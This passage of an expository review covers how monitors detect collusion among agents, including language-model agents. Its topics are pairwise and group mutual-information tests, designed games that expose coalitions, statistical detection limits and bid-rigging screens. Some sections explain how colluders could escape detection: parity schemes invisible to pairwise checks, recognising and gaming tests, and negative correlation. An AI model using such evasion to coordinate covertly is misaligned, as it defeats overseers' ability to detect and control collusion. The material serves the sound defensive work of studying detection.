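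In a real market the links can be much stronger. Xu and colleagues also analysed 77,684 bids from an auction on the Ethereum blockchain, where 39 specialised bidders compete to assemble the next block of transactions. Some operators legally bid under several names. After Xu and colleagues removed the pairs they could identify as sharing an operator, 5% of the remaining pairs still had correlations above 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time lowered that cutoff to 0.50, or about 0.21 bits under the same assumption of normality. To accuse no more than 5% of these pairs, a monitor has to set its threshold at that level, and would miss the colluders in the rock-paper-scissors example.

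More data would not help. Among 55 pairs with long shared records, using up to thirty times as many rounds reduced the correlation expected by chance from 0.153 to 0.028, but the observed correlation only from 0.910 to 0.893. Nobody knows how many of the remaining pairs were honest, so the right threshold may be lower. Even so, a monitor should set the threshold using pairs in the same market that it has good reason to trust, not just shuffled records.

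The same caution applies to language-model agents that exchange messages. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, notes that mutual information between actions may flag exchanges that involve no collusion. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) warns that common input can also raise the mutual information between agents' internal states.

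### Groups that no pair reveals

Three or more agents can coordinate perfectly while every pair looks independent. In three-player rock-paper-scissors, a round is a draw if all three moves are the same or all three are different. Suppose A, B and C all advance to the next stage, at a fourth player's expense, if they keep drawing. They number rock 0, paper 1 and scissors 2. A and B choose at random and tell C, who picks the move that makes the total divisible by three. If A plays paper and B plays scissors, the total is already 3, so C plays rock. If both play paper, C plays paper too.

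Every round is then a draw. A's move alone gives no information about C's, because B's move is equally likely to be any of the three. The same is true of the other pairs, so each pair has a mutual information of zero. But A's and B's moves together determine C's completely, so I(A,B;C) is 1.585 bits. This is a three-move version of a parity check, in which the last digit of a number depends on all the others together but not on any single one.

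A monitor can look for such groups by calculating the mutual information between one agent's move and the joint moves of two others. In this game the average excess is about 11.5/T bits, four times that for a pair. There are also more groups to check, since a hundred players form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples. The monitor also has to see all three members of a group. If it sees each player with probability 0.3, it sees all three only 2.7% of the time, and records of just two members contain no trace of the scheme.

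Riedl measured dependence of this kind in groups of ten language-model agents, though not to detect collusion. The agents had to guess numbers that added up to a hidden target. They could not communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they had to complement each other. One of Riedl's measures is how much better three agents' guesses predict the group's next error than the best pair's guesses do. A positive value would not show that the three had a private arrangement, because all ten agents react to the same public feedback.

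Knowing what colluders want can make them much easier to detect. Three honest players who choose at random draw a third of their rounds, so the chance of ten draws in a row is 1 in 59,049. A monitor can count draws without estimating mutual information or searching through triples of moves, but its designer has to suspect in advance that someone benefits from a draw.

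## Designed games that reveal coalitions

A platform that sets the rules of a market can give agents a game in which colluders should act differently from independent agents, instead of waiting for signs of collusion in ordinary play. Ride-hailing is a natural example because groups of drivers have logged off together to push up fares, and the companies control the offers each driver gets.

In *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*, Xu, Ling and Fang (2023) call this problem coalition structure learning. Each of n agents belongs to exactly one secret coalition, which may have no other members. The members of a coalition share their payoffs, so they act like a single player who maximises the total. The monitor presents the agents with a series of games, sees very little of each, and has to work out which agents belong to each coalition, whereas Bonjour and colleagues' method looks for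 a single coalition.

### A choice that only a partner would make

Suppose a platform hosts bookshops A and B and gives B's agent a switch that is off by default. If the agent turns it on, B pays €1 and A receives €2.

| B's choice | A gets | B gets | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch off | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Turn it on | €2 | −€1 | €1 |

B leaves the switch off if it cares only about its own profit, but turns it on if the two shops pool their profits, because the pair gains €1. These payoffs come from *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024), which calls the game a directed prisoner's dilemma.

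The 2023 paper uses an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents have a choice. Each gets 1 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. The monitor proposes that both defect. Strangers accept, since cooperating alone would reduce an agent's payoff from 1 to 0. Partners cooperate instead, which raises their total from 2 to 6.

The monitor can test a whole group of suspects at once by adding up the payoffs of many of these small games to make a single game. For example, suppose agent 1 plays a separate dilemma with each of agents 2 to 6. Some agent will then deviate from the proposal if at least one of the five is agent 1's partner.

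### One bit per game

Xu, Ling and Fang assume that the monitor learns only whether anybody deviated, which is one bit of information per game. It could test every pair separately, but that takes n(n − 1)/2 games, or 4,950 for 100 agents. Their algorithm, Iterative Grouping, repeatedly halves the list of suspects:

1. Start by treating every agent as a coalition of one.
2. Choose an agent and have it play the dilemma with everyone outside its known coalition.
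3. If nobody deviates, the coalition is complete. Move on to the next agent.
4. If somebody deviates, split the suspects into two halves and play the game with the first half only. Keep that half if somebody deviates, and the other half if nobody does. Continue until one suspect is left.
5. Merge the known coalitions of the agent and this suspect, and return to step 2.

In the paper's example, the coalitions are {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6} and {5}. The monitor first has agent 1 play with all the others, then with agents 2 and 3, then with 2 alone. Somebody deviates in all three games, so agents 1 and 2 are partners. The monitor then has agent 1 play with agents 3 to 6, with 3 and 4, and with 3 alone. Somebody deviates in the first two of these games but not in the third, so agent 4 is also a partner. In a seventh game, agent 1 plays with 3, 5 and 6 and nobody deviates, so the first coalition is complete.

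Finding a new partner takes at most 1 + ⌈log₂ n⌉ games, where the brackets mean rounding up. There can be at most n − 1 mergers, and confirming that no partners are left adds one game per agent. The total is therefore at most

$$(n-1)\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+2n-1.$$

### One bit per agent

A platform can often see which agents deviated, for example which drivers log off under a given fare. Xu, Feng and Fang show that the platform can then search for every agent's partner at the same time, by numbering the agents and looking for the lowest-numbered member of each agent's coalition.

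In the first round, every agent has a switch for each agent with a lower number. An agent that leaves all its switches off must be the lowest-numbered member of its coalition. The monitor then offers each of the other agents switches for only the lower-numbered half of the candidates. If the agent turns one on, the monitor keeps that half, and otherwise it keeps the other half.

Suppose the coalitions are {1, 4} and {2, 3}. In the first round, agents 3 and 4 turn on a switch and agents 1 and 2 do not. In the second round, agents 3 and 4 each have a switch for agent 1 only. Agent 4 turns its switch on, so its partner is 1. Agent 3 leaves its switch off, so its partner must be 2. The search takes two rounds here and never more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1.

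### The smallest possible number of games

No algorithm could do the job with very few games, because k one-bit answers can produce only 2ᵏ different records, and each possible division needs a record of its own. Ten agents can form 115,975 different divisions. Sixteen games give 65,536 records and seventeen give 131,072, so the monitor needs at least 17. In general, the number of divisions is the Bell number Bₙ, and

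$$\text{one-bit games}\ \ge\ \lceil\log_2 B_n\rceil,\qquad \text{rounds with } n \text{ bits}\ \ge\ \left\lceil\frac{\log_2 B_n}{n}\right\rceil.$$

For 100 agents, Bₙ is about 4.8 × 10¹¹⁵, which gives 385 one-bit games, or 4 rounds with 100 bits each.

| Agents | One-bit games, minimum | Iterative Grouping, at most | Testing every pair | Rounds with one bit per agent, minimum | Simultaneous search, at most |
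|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 55 | 45 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 385 | 892 | 4,950 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 6,403 | 11,989 | 499,500 | 7 | 11 |

Iterative Grouping is close to optimal only for very large populations. At 1,000 agents its guarantee is still almost twice the minimum, and with fewer than 13 agents, testing every pair has the better guarantee. Pairwise testing can also be efficient in larger populations if there are few coalitions. *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (2025) gives the number of tests as proportional to the number of agents times the number of groups, provided each test can depend on earlier results. But in a mostly honest market almost every agent is a group of its own, so the number of tests again grows with the square of the population.

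### Roads, networks and auctions

Few monitors can set payoffs freely, so both papers also study restricted types of game, such as congestion games. Suppose driver A must take the main road, where each driver's delay in minutes equals the number of drivers on it. Driver B can take the same road or a side road, where the delay is always 2.5 minutes. A selfish B joins A, because 2 minutes is better than 2.5. But the two drivers' total delay is then 4 minutes, whereas it would be 3.5 if B took the side road. B therefore takes the side road only if A is its partner. The guarantees are the same as before, because a combination of congestion games is itself a congestion game.

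In graphical games, each agent's payoff depends on at most d others. If two agents have no effect on each other in a game, the monitor cannot tell from it whether those two alone form a coalition, so it must link every pair in at least one round. Even with one bit per agent, this takes at least (n − 1)/d rounds for n agents. Xu, Feng and Fang's algorithm needs at most 2n/d + 2 log₂ d + 1 rounds. With 1,000 agents and d = 10, the lower bound is 100 rounds and the algorithm needs at most about 208, compared with 11 when the monitor can link everyone at once.

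The auction version is the most practical. The highest bidder wins and pays the higher of the second-highest bid and its own reserve price, which the auctioneer can set differently for each bidder. Suppose bidder 1 values an item at €10 and nobody else values it at more than €7. The auctioneer sets a reserve of €7 for the suspects and €10 for everyone else. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 pays €10 and gains nothing. If bidder 1 has a partner among the suspects, the partner can buy the item for €7 and pass it on, and the pair gains €3.

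With one bit per auction, the auctioneer must know the bidders' values in advance but doesn't need to control them. It can test only the bidder who values the current item most, so it has to wait until each bidder has had enough turns. Xu, Ling and Fang prove that, for large n, this takes at most about 4.16 n log₂ n auctions on average. The version with one bit per agent takes at most (1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1 rounds, where c is the size of the largest coalition. That is about 45 rounds for 1,000 agents in coalitions of up to three, but this version requires the platform to set the bidders' values as well as their reserve prices.

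### Simulations with 1,000 bidders

Xu, Ling and Fang tested the one-bit auction algorithm with up to 1,000 simulated bidders, far more than in any of the pricing experiments. They ran each setting 100 times with randomly drawn values. The table shows how many auctions it took for 50%, 90% and 99% of the runs with 1,000 bidders to reach the correct division.

| Coalitions | 50% of runs | 90% | 99% |
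|---|---|---|---|
| One coalition of all bidders | 11,306 | 11,401 | 11,482 |
| Every bidder separate | 6,610 | 7,294 | 7,915 |
| Random number of coalitions | 16,055 | 18,009 | 19,510 |

The theoretical guarantee for 99% is about 4.1 million auctions, so the algorithm did far better than its worst case. But the figures for separate bidders look too low, because the algorithm cannot stop until every bidder has had the highest value at least once. This takes about 7,500 auctions on average by the paper's formula, and one run in ten should need more than 9,100.

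These simulations measure only the number of auctions. The bidders followed the assumed behaviour exactly, so the results provide no evidence that real agents would do so. *Deviate or Not* reports no experiments.

### What intervention adds

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary behaviour often contains too little information to determine what agents want. If two bookshops always charge €14, years of price data may not reveal whether they share profits, but under the assumptions above, a single round with the switch would reveal it.

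The monitor can also learn about agents whose actions it never sees. If it sees B but not A, it can still offer B a switch that pays A. As in the audits of single sellers, it does not need to see both partners. The monitor should give the lowest numbers to the agents it cannot see, so that the visible ones hold the switches.

Xu, Feng and Fang leave open the case where the monitor sees a different subset of agents each round. Their algorithm seems easy to adapt to this case, because each agent's search depends only on that agent's answers, so the monitor can repeat a question until it sees the response. For 100 agents, each visible in a random 30% of rounds, collecting one agent's eight answers would take about 27 rounds on average, and finishing the search for all 100 would take about 50.

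### Coalitions the test would miss

The most important assumption is that partners share payoffs, which tacit colluders generally don't do. If the two bookshops collude tacitly, each still maximises only its own profit, so B would leave the switch off and the monitor would classify the shops as separate. A forced price cut is a better test for tacit collusion, while the switch suits cartels that divide their profits and shops that secretly have the same owner.

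Honest agents can also look like partners. A language model trained to be helpful might turn on every switch because this increases the total payoff, and the monitor would then put everyone in one coalition. Repeated rounds of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma could also create the tacit collusion that a regulator wants to prevent. The directed version reduces this risk because only the higher-numbered agent in each pair has a switch, so the other cannot reciprocate.

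Both papers assume that agents do not recognise the test. A coalition that recognised it could leave the switch off and lose only €1, while the two bookshops together gain €100 a day by colluding. Larger payoffs would make hiding more expensive, but the platform would have to fund them. B could also spend €1 to make an innocent rival look like its partner. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits, since agents could otherwise behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Random timing helps little if the game looks strange. This favours auctions, where reserve prices may vary anyway.

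The division must also stay fixed during the search. Iterative Grouping never separates agents it has merged, so a coalition that broke up halfway through 892 games would still appear in the final result. A search that lasts eight rounds is less likely to have this problem. Neither algorithm allows for overlapping coalitions, as when B shares profits with A on paperbacks and with C on textbooks.

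### Noisy answers and agents that are still learning

Mistakes are particularly damaging when the monitor gets only one bit per game. If each agent deviates by accident 1% of the time, a game with 100 honest agents has a 63% chance of at least one accidental deviation, which the monitor cannot tell from a real coalition. With 1,000 agents, a false alarm is almost certain.

Seeing each agent's answer helps but isn't enough. Among 100 honest agents, the chance of at least one accidental deviation in the first round is still 63%. The simultaneous search has no final check, so it would then always name a partner for the agent that made the mistake. The monitor could add a check by offering a switch for the suspected partner alone. It could also ask every question five times and use the majority answer. This would take 40 rounds instead of 8, and all the answers would be correct more than 99%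 of the time.

Repeating a question helps only if the mistakes are independent. An agent that misunderstands the game will probably give the same wrong answer every time. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) studies how to recover a division exactly when a limited number of pairwise answers are wrong, but it also assumes that errors do not persist when the monitor repeats a question.

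Learning agents create a different problem because their answers depend on earlier games. Suppose B's agent picks whichever option would have earned its coalition more so far. For 50 rounds, its switch pays a group that includes its partner A, so turning it on builds up a €50 lead over leaving it off. The monitor then removes A from the group. Turning the switch on now loses €1 a round, but B's agent keeps doing it for about 50 rounds, until that lead is gone. A monitor that relied on the agent's first few answers after the change would look for B's partner in the wrong half.

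Zhang and colleagues describe the same difficulty for no-regret learners in general. If a monitor raises and lowers a payment to find the point at which an agent switches options, past payments distort the result. Their monitor instead keeps adjusting the payments to minimise the agent's total reward, while the agent tries to maximise it. Over time, the average payments cancel out the differences in value between the agent's options, which reveals how much it values each one. With several agents, the monitor also sends signals, and each agent learns separately how to act under each signal.

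They prove that this recovers every agent's preferences to within ε in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² times a power of M, the number of possible combinations of actions. With 100 agents and two actions each, M is about 10³⁰, so the guarantee is useless in practice for a large population. Finding coalitions should be easier than recovering complete preferences, but neither coalition paper tests its algorithm on agents that learn. A platform could give each question its own label and ignore the answers until behaviour settles, but every question would then need a separate learning period.

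## How small a colluding group can be found in a large population

A monitor that sets the payoffs can search 1,000 agents with a handful of well-chosen games. A monitor that can only watch has a harder task, because it must find a few colluders among many agents whose actions vary for reasons unrelated to collusion. No experiment so far has measured how well watching alone works in a large population of learning agents, but statisticians have worked out the limits of detection for a simplified version of the problem.

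### A hidden group with correlated actions

*Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2015) studies n series of numbers over T rounds. Each series could be one seller's daily price changes on a marketplace, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If nobody colludes, the series are independent and normally distributed. Otherwise, the price changes of some k of the n sellers have pairwise correlations of at least ρ, and the monitor doesn't know which k.

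One way to picture ρ is as a secret signal. Suppose that in each round the colluders all receive the same random number V, and colluder i's action is

$$X_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,V+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Y_i,$$

where Yᵢ is the seller's own independent variation. At ρ = 0.1, the signal accounts for a tenth of the variance in each colluder's actions and the other nine tenths are noise. The monitor has three natural tests.

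### The population total

The simplest test adds up all n actions in each round and checks whether the total varies too much. Independent actions largely cancel out, so the total has a variance of n. Colluders move together, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of colluders adds ρ to the variance. The relative increase is therefore ρk(k − 1)/n. With T rounds, the monitor can estimate the variance only to within a relative error of about √(2/T), so the test needs

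$$\rho \gtrsim \frac{n}{k^2\sqrt{T}},$$

leaving out a constant factor. This matches the condition that Arias-Castro and colleagues prove.

If ten of 1,000 agents collude and their actions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they raise the variance of the total from 1,000 to 1,045, or 4.5%. With 1,000 rounds of records, the error in estimating that variance is also about 4.5%, so the monitor would usually miss them. A hundred colluders with the same correlation would raise the variance almost sixfold.

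### The strongest pair

The monitor can instead calculate the correlation between every two agents and look at the highest one. For an independent pair, the estimate scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. The largest of N such estimates is around √(2 ln N/T), and since there are about n²/2 pairs, the test needs

$$\rho \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{T}}.$$

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that √(5 ln n/T) is enough when n and T are large, which is 0.19 for 1,000 agents and 1,000 rounds. The formula does not include the size of the cartel, because the test uses one pair at a time. In practice a larger cartel is somewhat easier to detect, since it has more pairs and one of them is likely to look stronger than it is.

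### A scan of every group

The third test applies the first one to every possible group of k agents and keeps the highest result. When the group tested is the colluding one, no honest agents dilute the signal. The variance of a group's total is k if its members are independent and k(1 + ρ(k − 1)) if they collude, a relative increase of about ρk.

The price is the number of groups. Its logarithm is roughly k ln(n/k), so by chance the most extreme honest group will exceed its expected variance by about 2√(k ln(n/k)/T). Setting ρk equal to this and dropping the constant gives

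$$\rho \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{\log(n/k)}{kT}},$$

provided that T is much larger than k ln(n/k). In shorter records the threshold is about log(n/k)/T.

These formulas show how the tests scale, but they leave out the constants needed to calculate exact detection thresholds. The table uses approximate constants to estimate the lowest correlation each test would detect with 80% power, given 1,000 agents, 1,000 rounds and a 5% false-positive rate for the whole population.

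| Colluders | Population total | Strongest pair | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | 0.19 | – |
| 10 | never | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.06 | 0.017 |

"Never" means that the test has less than 80% power even if the colluders act identically. The scan's figures are slightly pessimistic because the calculation counts overlapping groups as separate tests. With 100 colluders, the total does better than the scan because a tenth of the population moves together and the monitor doesn't have to correct for searching many possible groups.

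Arias-Castro and colleagues also prove that no other test could do much better. When the group is much smaller than √n and the records are long, no method can detect it if ρ is far below the scan's threshold. For larger groups, testing the population total is close to the best possible method over a wide range of conditions.

When the record is very short, with T much smaller than ln n (about 7 for 1,000 agents), no test can find a small group unless ρ is close to 1. *Detection of Correlations* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2012) had already shown this for a single round. With so few rounds, the monitor can only look for near-copies, such as ten sellers whose price changes match almost to the cent.

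### Why the scan is usually out of reach

A population of a thousand agents contains about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten. A computer checking a billion groups per second would need about eight million years to check them all. The question is whether a faster algorithm could get the same result without checking every group.

Fast methods probably can't detect colluding groups as small as exhaustive search can, according to a line of research that began with *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013). The argument is based on a comparison with the planted clique problem. In an example of this problem with 1,000 people, any two are friends with probability one half, except that the members of a hidden group are all friends with each other. Exhaustive search can detect the group once it has a little over 20 members. Every known fast method needs a group of around √1,000, or 32, and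 many computer scientists believe that no fast method can detect much smaller ones.

Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, prove a link between this belief and a close relative of the colluder problem, in which the colluders' variances are also slightly higher. In the terms used here, a fast test for this related problem that worked at correlations well below 1/√T would also solve planted clique problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The strongest-pair test already reaches 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. The result applies to groups much smaller than both √n and √T. For the smallest groups, it holds even if planted cliques are considerably easier to find than people believe.

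If the conjecture is right, a monitor with ordinary computers can do little better than compare pairs when it looks for a small cartel in a long record. The loss is at most a factor of about √k, and it appears modest in the table for ten colluders (0.11 instead of 0.07). In short records there may be no loss. Arias-Castro and colleagues describe a fast approximation that comes close to the scan when T is below about k ln(n/k), or 46 rounds for ten colluders among 1,000. It replaces the search over groups with a smoother optimisation problem.

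Outside knowledge of who could have colluded can also make the scan feasible and reduce the data needed. If 1,000 petrol stations stand along one road and only runs of ten neighbours could plausibly collude, the monitor has only about 1,000 groups to check, which takes a moment. Fewer groups also mean fewer chances for a false alarm, so the correlation needed for detection falls from 0.07 to about 0.03.

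### What a larger population costs

Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. If the monitor tests each pair at a false-positive rate of 1%, it can expect an average of 0.45 false alarms among ten honest agents and about 5,000 among 1,000. Ten colluders among the 1,000 form 45 colluding pairs, so even if the test flagged all of them, fewer than 1% of the flagged pairs would be colluding.

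As in the audits of single sellers, a stricter threshold solves this problem with only a modest increase in the number of rounds needed. With T = 1,000, the largest chance correlation rises only from about 0.09 among 45 pairs to about 0.16 among 499,500, because large chance correlations are rare. To detect one colluding pair with 80% power while keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the monitor needs about 2.4 times as many rounds for 1,000 agents as for ten.

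Testing the population total avoids this false-alarm problem because it is a single test, but variation among honest agents obscures the cartel's signal. If the population grows from 1,000 to 10,000 and the cartel stays the same size, the total needs ten times the correlation or a hundred times as many rounds, while the strongest-pair test needs only about 28% more rounds. Pairwise comparison is therefore much better for detecting a small cartel in a growing market, as long as the honest agents are independent.

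### Unseen agents and unseen rounds

Suppose ten of 1,000 agents are colluding and the monitor sees a random 100 of them. On average, the sample includes one colluder, and the chance that it includes at least two is about 26%. In the other 74% of cases, the record contains no colluding pair, so more data on the same agents will not help. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least two colluders, the monitor would have to watch about 340 agents.

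If the monitor sees only a share q of the agents, the number of agents n and the number of colluders k are both multiplied by q. The weakest correlation detectable from the population total then rises by a factor of 1/q, while the weakest detectable by the scan rises by roughly 1/√q. The strongest-pair test is hardly affected if the monitor still sees at least two colluders.

If the monitor records each agent in a random share q of rounds, independently of the others, two agents have only about q²T recorded rounds in common. The noise in their correlation and the correlation required for detection therefore both grow by a factor of 1/q. The table compares three ways to record 100,000 actions from 1,000 agents, ten of them colluders, over 1,000 rounds.

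| What the monitor records | Rounds shared by each visible pair | Chance of seeing at least two colluders | Largest correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents in every round | 1,000 | 26% | about 0.13 |
| All agents in the same 100 rounds | 100 | 100% | about 0.5 |
| Each agent in its own random 10% of rounds | about 10 | 100% | close to 1 |

The last option collects as many actions as the others but is useless for comparing pairs. If colluders are strongly correlated, the monitor should record everyone in the same few rounds. If the correlation is weak, it has to follow fewer agents for longer, and it may miss the colluders. It could also rotate the sample, keeping each batch of agents long enough to compare them properly.

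### Honest agents that are not independent

All these thresholds depend on honest agents acting independently, and the population total is extremely sensitive to departures from independence. If every pair among 1,000 honest agents has a correlation of 0.0001, perhaps because they all react slightly to the weather, the variance of the total rises by 10%, which is more than the 9% rise caused by ten colluders who copy each other exactly.

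The strongest-pair test can tolerate only a little more correlation between honest agents. In the simulated auctions described earlier, copies of the same language model had an average correlation of 0.053 after adjustment for public information. With a thousand agents correlated at that level and a record of 1,000 rounds, the test would wrongly flag about 110 pairs, at a threshold meant to give any false alarm in only 5% of honest populations.

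If a shock affects everyone equally, the monitor can remove it by subtracting each round's average action. This also sets the population total to zero, so the monitor can then use only the other two tests. *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation* (Kotekal and Gao, 2021) analyses common shocks in a related problem, where the monitor looks for agents whose average level has shifted, as when some sellers raise their prices. Weak shocks make no difference. Strong shocks help expose a small group, because subtracting the average leaves little noise. Moderate shocks make detection harder when nearly everyone has shifted, because the shift then looks like the shock. For the same reason, a cartel of almost all sellers could be hard to distinguish from a rise in costs.

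Shocks that affect only some honest agents are worse than shocks that affect all agents. If twenty sellers use the same warehouse and it closes for a day, they form a correlated subset of the kind the tests are designed to detect.

Learning agents also violate the assumption that rounds are independent. A Q-learning agent that has mostly stopped experimenting charges nearly the same price in each round as in the one before. If each agent's actions have a correlation of 0.9 from one round to the next, 1,000 rounds give a monitor comparing two agents only as much evidence as about 105 independent rounds. The largest chance correlation between any two of 1,000 honest agents then rises from 0.16 to about 0.5. Trends that many agents share while they learn can raise it further.

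The assumption of normality matters less for moderate correlations, because averages over many rounds are approximately normal. But with half a million comparisons, the threshold for detection lies in the far tails of the distribution, where the approximation is weakest. An agent that keeps one price for weeks and then makes a huge cut can correlate highly with another agent because of a single coincidence.

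Colluders may also avoid positive correlation. If ten bidders take turns to win in random order, the wins of any two have a correlation of −1/9, because those two never win the same auction. A monitor could also look for large negative correlations, but the correlations between pairs in a group of ten cannot all be below −1/9. Arias-Castro and colleagues leave correlations of arbitrary sign as an open problem.

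### Screens for bid rigging

Human cartels offer some evidence on how detection works outside the simplified model. In bid rigging, firms that should compete for a contract agree who will win it, and the others submit higher "cover" bids to appear to compete. The closest equivalent of the strongest-pair test, developed by the economists Bajari and Ye, estimates how each firm's bids depend on its costs, then checks whether the unexplained parts are correlated between firms. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020) report in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* that this test cleared too many guilty pairs when Imhof applied it to a known cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino.

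Their own method looks at the spread of bids within each tender. It uses simple statistics called screens, such as

- the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids as a percentage of their mean, and
- the gap between the two lowest bids, divided by the average gap between neighbouring bids.

Cover bids tend to be close to one another and far enough above the winning bid to be sure of losing. In Ticino, the coefficient of variation of the bids averaged 3.3% during the cartel and 9.5% afterwards. The relative gap between the lowest bids fell from an average of 2.9 to 1.0 after the cartel ended.

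The screens fail when outsiders also bid. Suppose four cartel members bid 100, 103, 104 and 105, and two outsiders bid 88 and 120. The coefficient of variation is 9.9% for all six bids, which looks competitive, but only 2.1% for the cartel's four. Wallimann and colleagues therefore calculate every screen for all possible groups of three and four bids in a tender, and record each screen's minimum, maximum, mean and median. This is in effect a small scan, and it is easy to compute because six bids contain only 15 groups of four, and ten bids contain 210.

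The search also makes honest groups look more suspicious, as any scan does. Competitive tenders in two other Swiss cases had an average coefficient of variation of 10.1%, but the lowest value in any group of four averaged 6.2%. For tenders with a cartel and outside competitors, the corresponding averages were 7.8% and 3.2%. The search therefore raised the ratio of the competitive average to the cartel average from 1.3 to about 2.

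### Complete and incomplete cartels

Wallimann and colleagues gave these statistics to a random forest, an algorithm that takes a majority vote among many decision trees. They trained it on three quarters of the tenders, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The data came from the See-Gaster and Graubünden cartels, in which construction firms rigged 310 tenders that had no outside bidders and 287 that did.

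| Cartel members in the tender | Average share of bidders in the cartel | Correct, whole-tender screens | Correct, with subgroups added | Rigged tenders caught, with subgroups | Honest tenders flagged, with subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 71% | 61% | 65% | 68% | 38% |
| At least 3 | 75% | 65% | 68% | 71% | 35% |
| At least 4 | 79% | 71% | 75% | 78% | 29% |
| At least 5 | 83% | 74% | 80% | 83% | 23% |
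| At least 6 | 88% | 77% | 82% | 85% | 21% |
| All bidders | 100% | 83% | 82% | 82% | 17% |

Across all versions of the random forest, accuracy was 81–83% for complete cartels and 61–84% for incomplete ones. The highest figure came from a version that also used contract size and the number of bids. It may be too high, because a tender with six cartel members and an outsider must have at least seven bids, and the number of bids was the most important predictor in the last three groups of incomplete cartels. The same selection could also make the subgroup screens look better than they are, since a tender with more bids has more groups in which to find a suspicious minimum.

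The false-positive rates are too high for the method to justify an accusation by itself. If one tender in ten were rigged and outsiders were common, as in the first row, only about one in six flagged tenders would be rigged. An authority would have to look for firms that repeatedly appear in suspicious tenders. More recent work, such as *Recurrent losers* (2026) and *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025), uses network methods to study such links between bidders.

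Outsiders add noise to the bidding records, and they may also change how a cartel behaves. Wallimann and colleagues also took the rigged Ticino tenders, where every firm had belonged to the cartel, and inserted between one and five simulated competitive bids. The subgroup method's accuracy was 83% with no added bids, 77% with one and 86% with five, so it did not fall steadily. In the real cases, accuracy was clearly lower when outsiders made up a larger share of the bidders. Wallimann and colleagues explain this difference by suggesting that cartels adapt. The See-Gaster firms decided together which contracts to leave open to competition, and they had less reason to collude when many outsiders were bidding. The Ticino simulation is also weak evidence, because the method had only 33 honest tenders for training and testing.

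An earlier and simpler method flags tenders whose bids have a coefficient of variation below 6 and a large gap between the lowest bids. The Swiss competition commission opened its See-Gaster investigation in 2013 mainly because of such an analysis, and in 2016 it fined the firms more than 5 million francs. The analysis had pointed to six firms, and the investigation later found two more. One of these had never bid in the canton whose records the analysts used. The other was so small that it appeared in too few suspicious tenders to stand out.

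The same fixed thresholds worked badly on other cartels. They classified 85% of tenders correctly for the complete cartel in Ticino, whose data had helped to set them, but only 62% for complete cartels in the combined See-Gaster and Graubünden data. There they caught a third of the rigged tenders. New thresholds for the same two screens raised accuracy to 82%. This adjustment was needed even though all three cartels consisted of road builders in one country, so thresholds learned from human firms would probably need at least as much adjustment before a monitor could use them on learning agents.

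## How soon an alarm can be raised: German petrol stations and running tests

The bid-rigging screens are applied to tenders that firms have already rigged. To limit the harm, a monitor must detect collusion while it is still forming, which is possible only if agents' behaviour changes before their customers pay more. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on this from a real market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They studied German petrol stations without knowing which used pricing algorithms.

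German stations must report each price change within a minute. The record covers all 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018, so the monitor has data on every agent and almost every action. The record omits sales and whether a person or a program set each price. Trade publications reported that pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017, but the software companies don't disclose their customers.

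### Inferring who uses an algorithm

In a working-paper version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for sudden changes in three habits, or markers:

- how many times a day the station changes its price,
- the average size of the changes, and
- how long it takes to change its price after its nearest rival within a kilometre has done so.

For each station and marker, they picked a week, fitted one average to the weeks before it and another to the weeks after, and allowed for the price of crude oil. An F-statistic measures how much the second average improves the fit. They repeated this for every possible week τ and kept the largest result:

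$$\text{QLR}=\max_{\tau}F(\tau).$$

This is the Quandt likelihood ratio test, and the week with the largest F is the most likely date of the break. Testing many weeks makes a large F more likely by chance, so the 5% threshold is 8.68, compared with about 3.84 for a week chosen in advance.

Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about six changes a day to nine. Response times fell from a little over an hour to 54 minutes. Any one marker can change for many reasons, so Assad and colleagues labelled a station an adopter only if its most likely breaks in at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, and more than half of their break dates were in the spring or summer of 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), who worked on the study, describe its final version in a summary with the same title. The final version replaces the size of price changes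 with two other markers, the station's responses to crude oil prices and to local weather, and labels about 20% of stations as adopters.

### Did margins rise?

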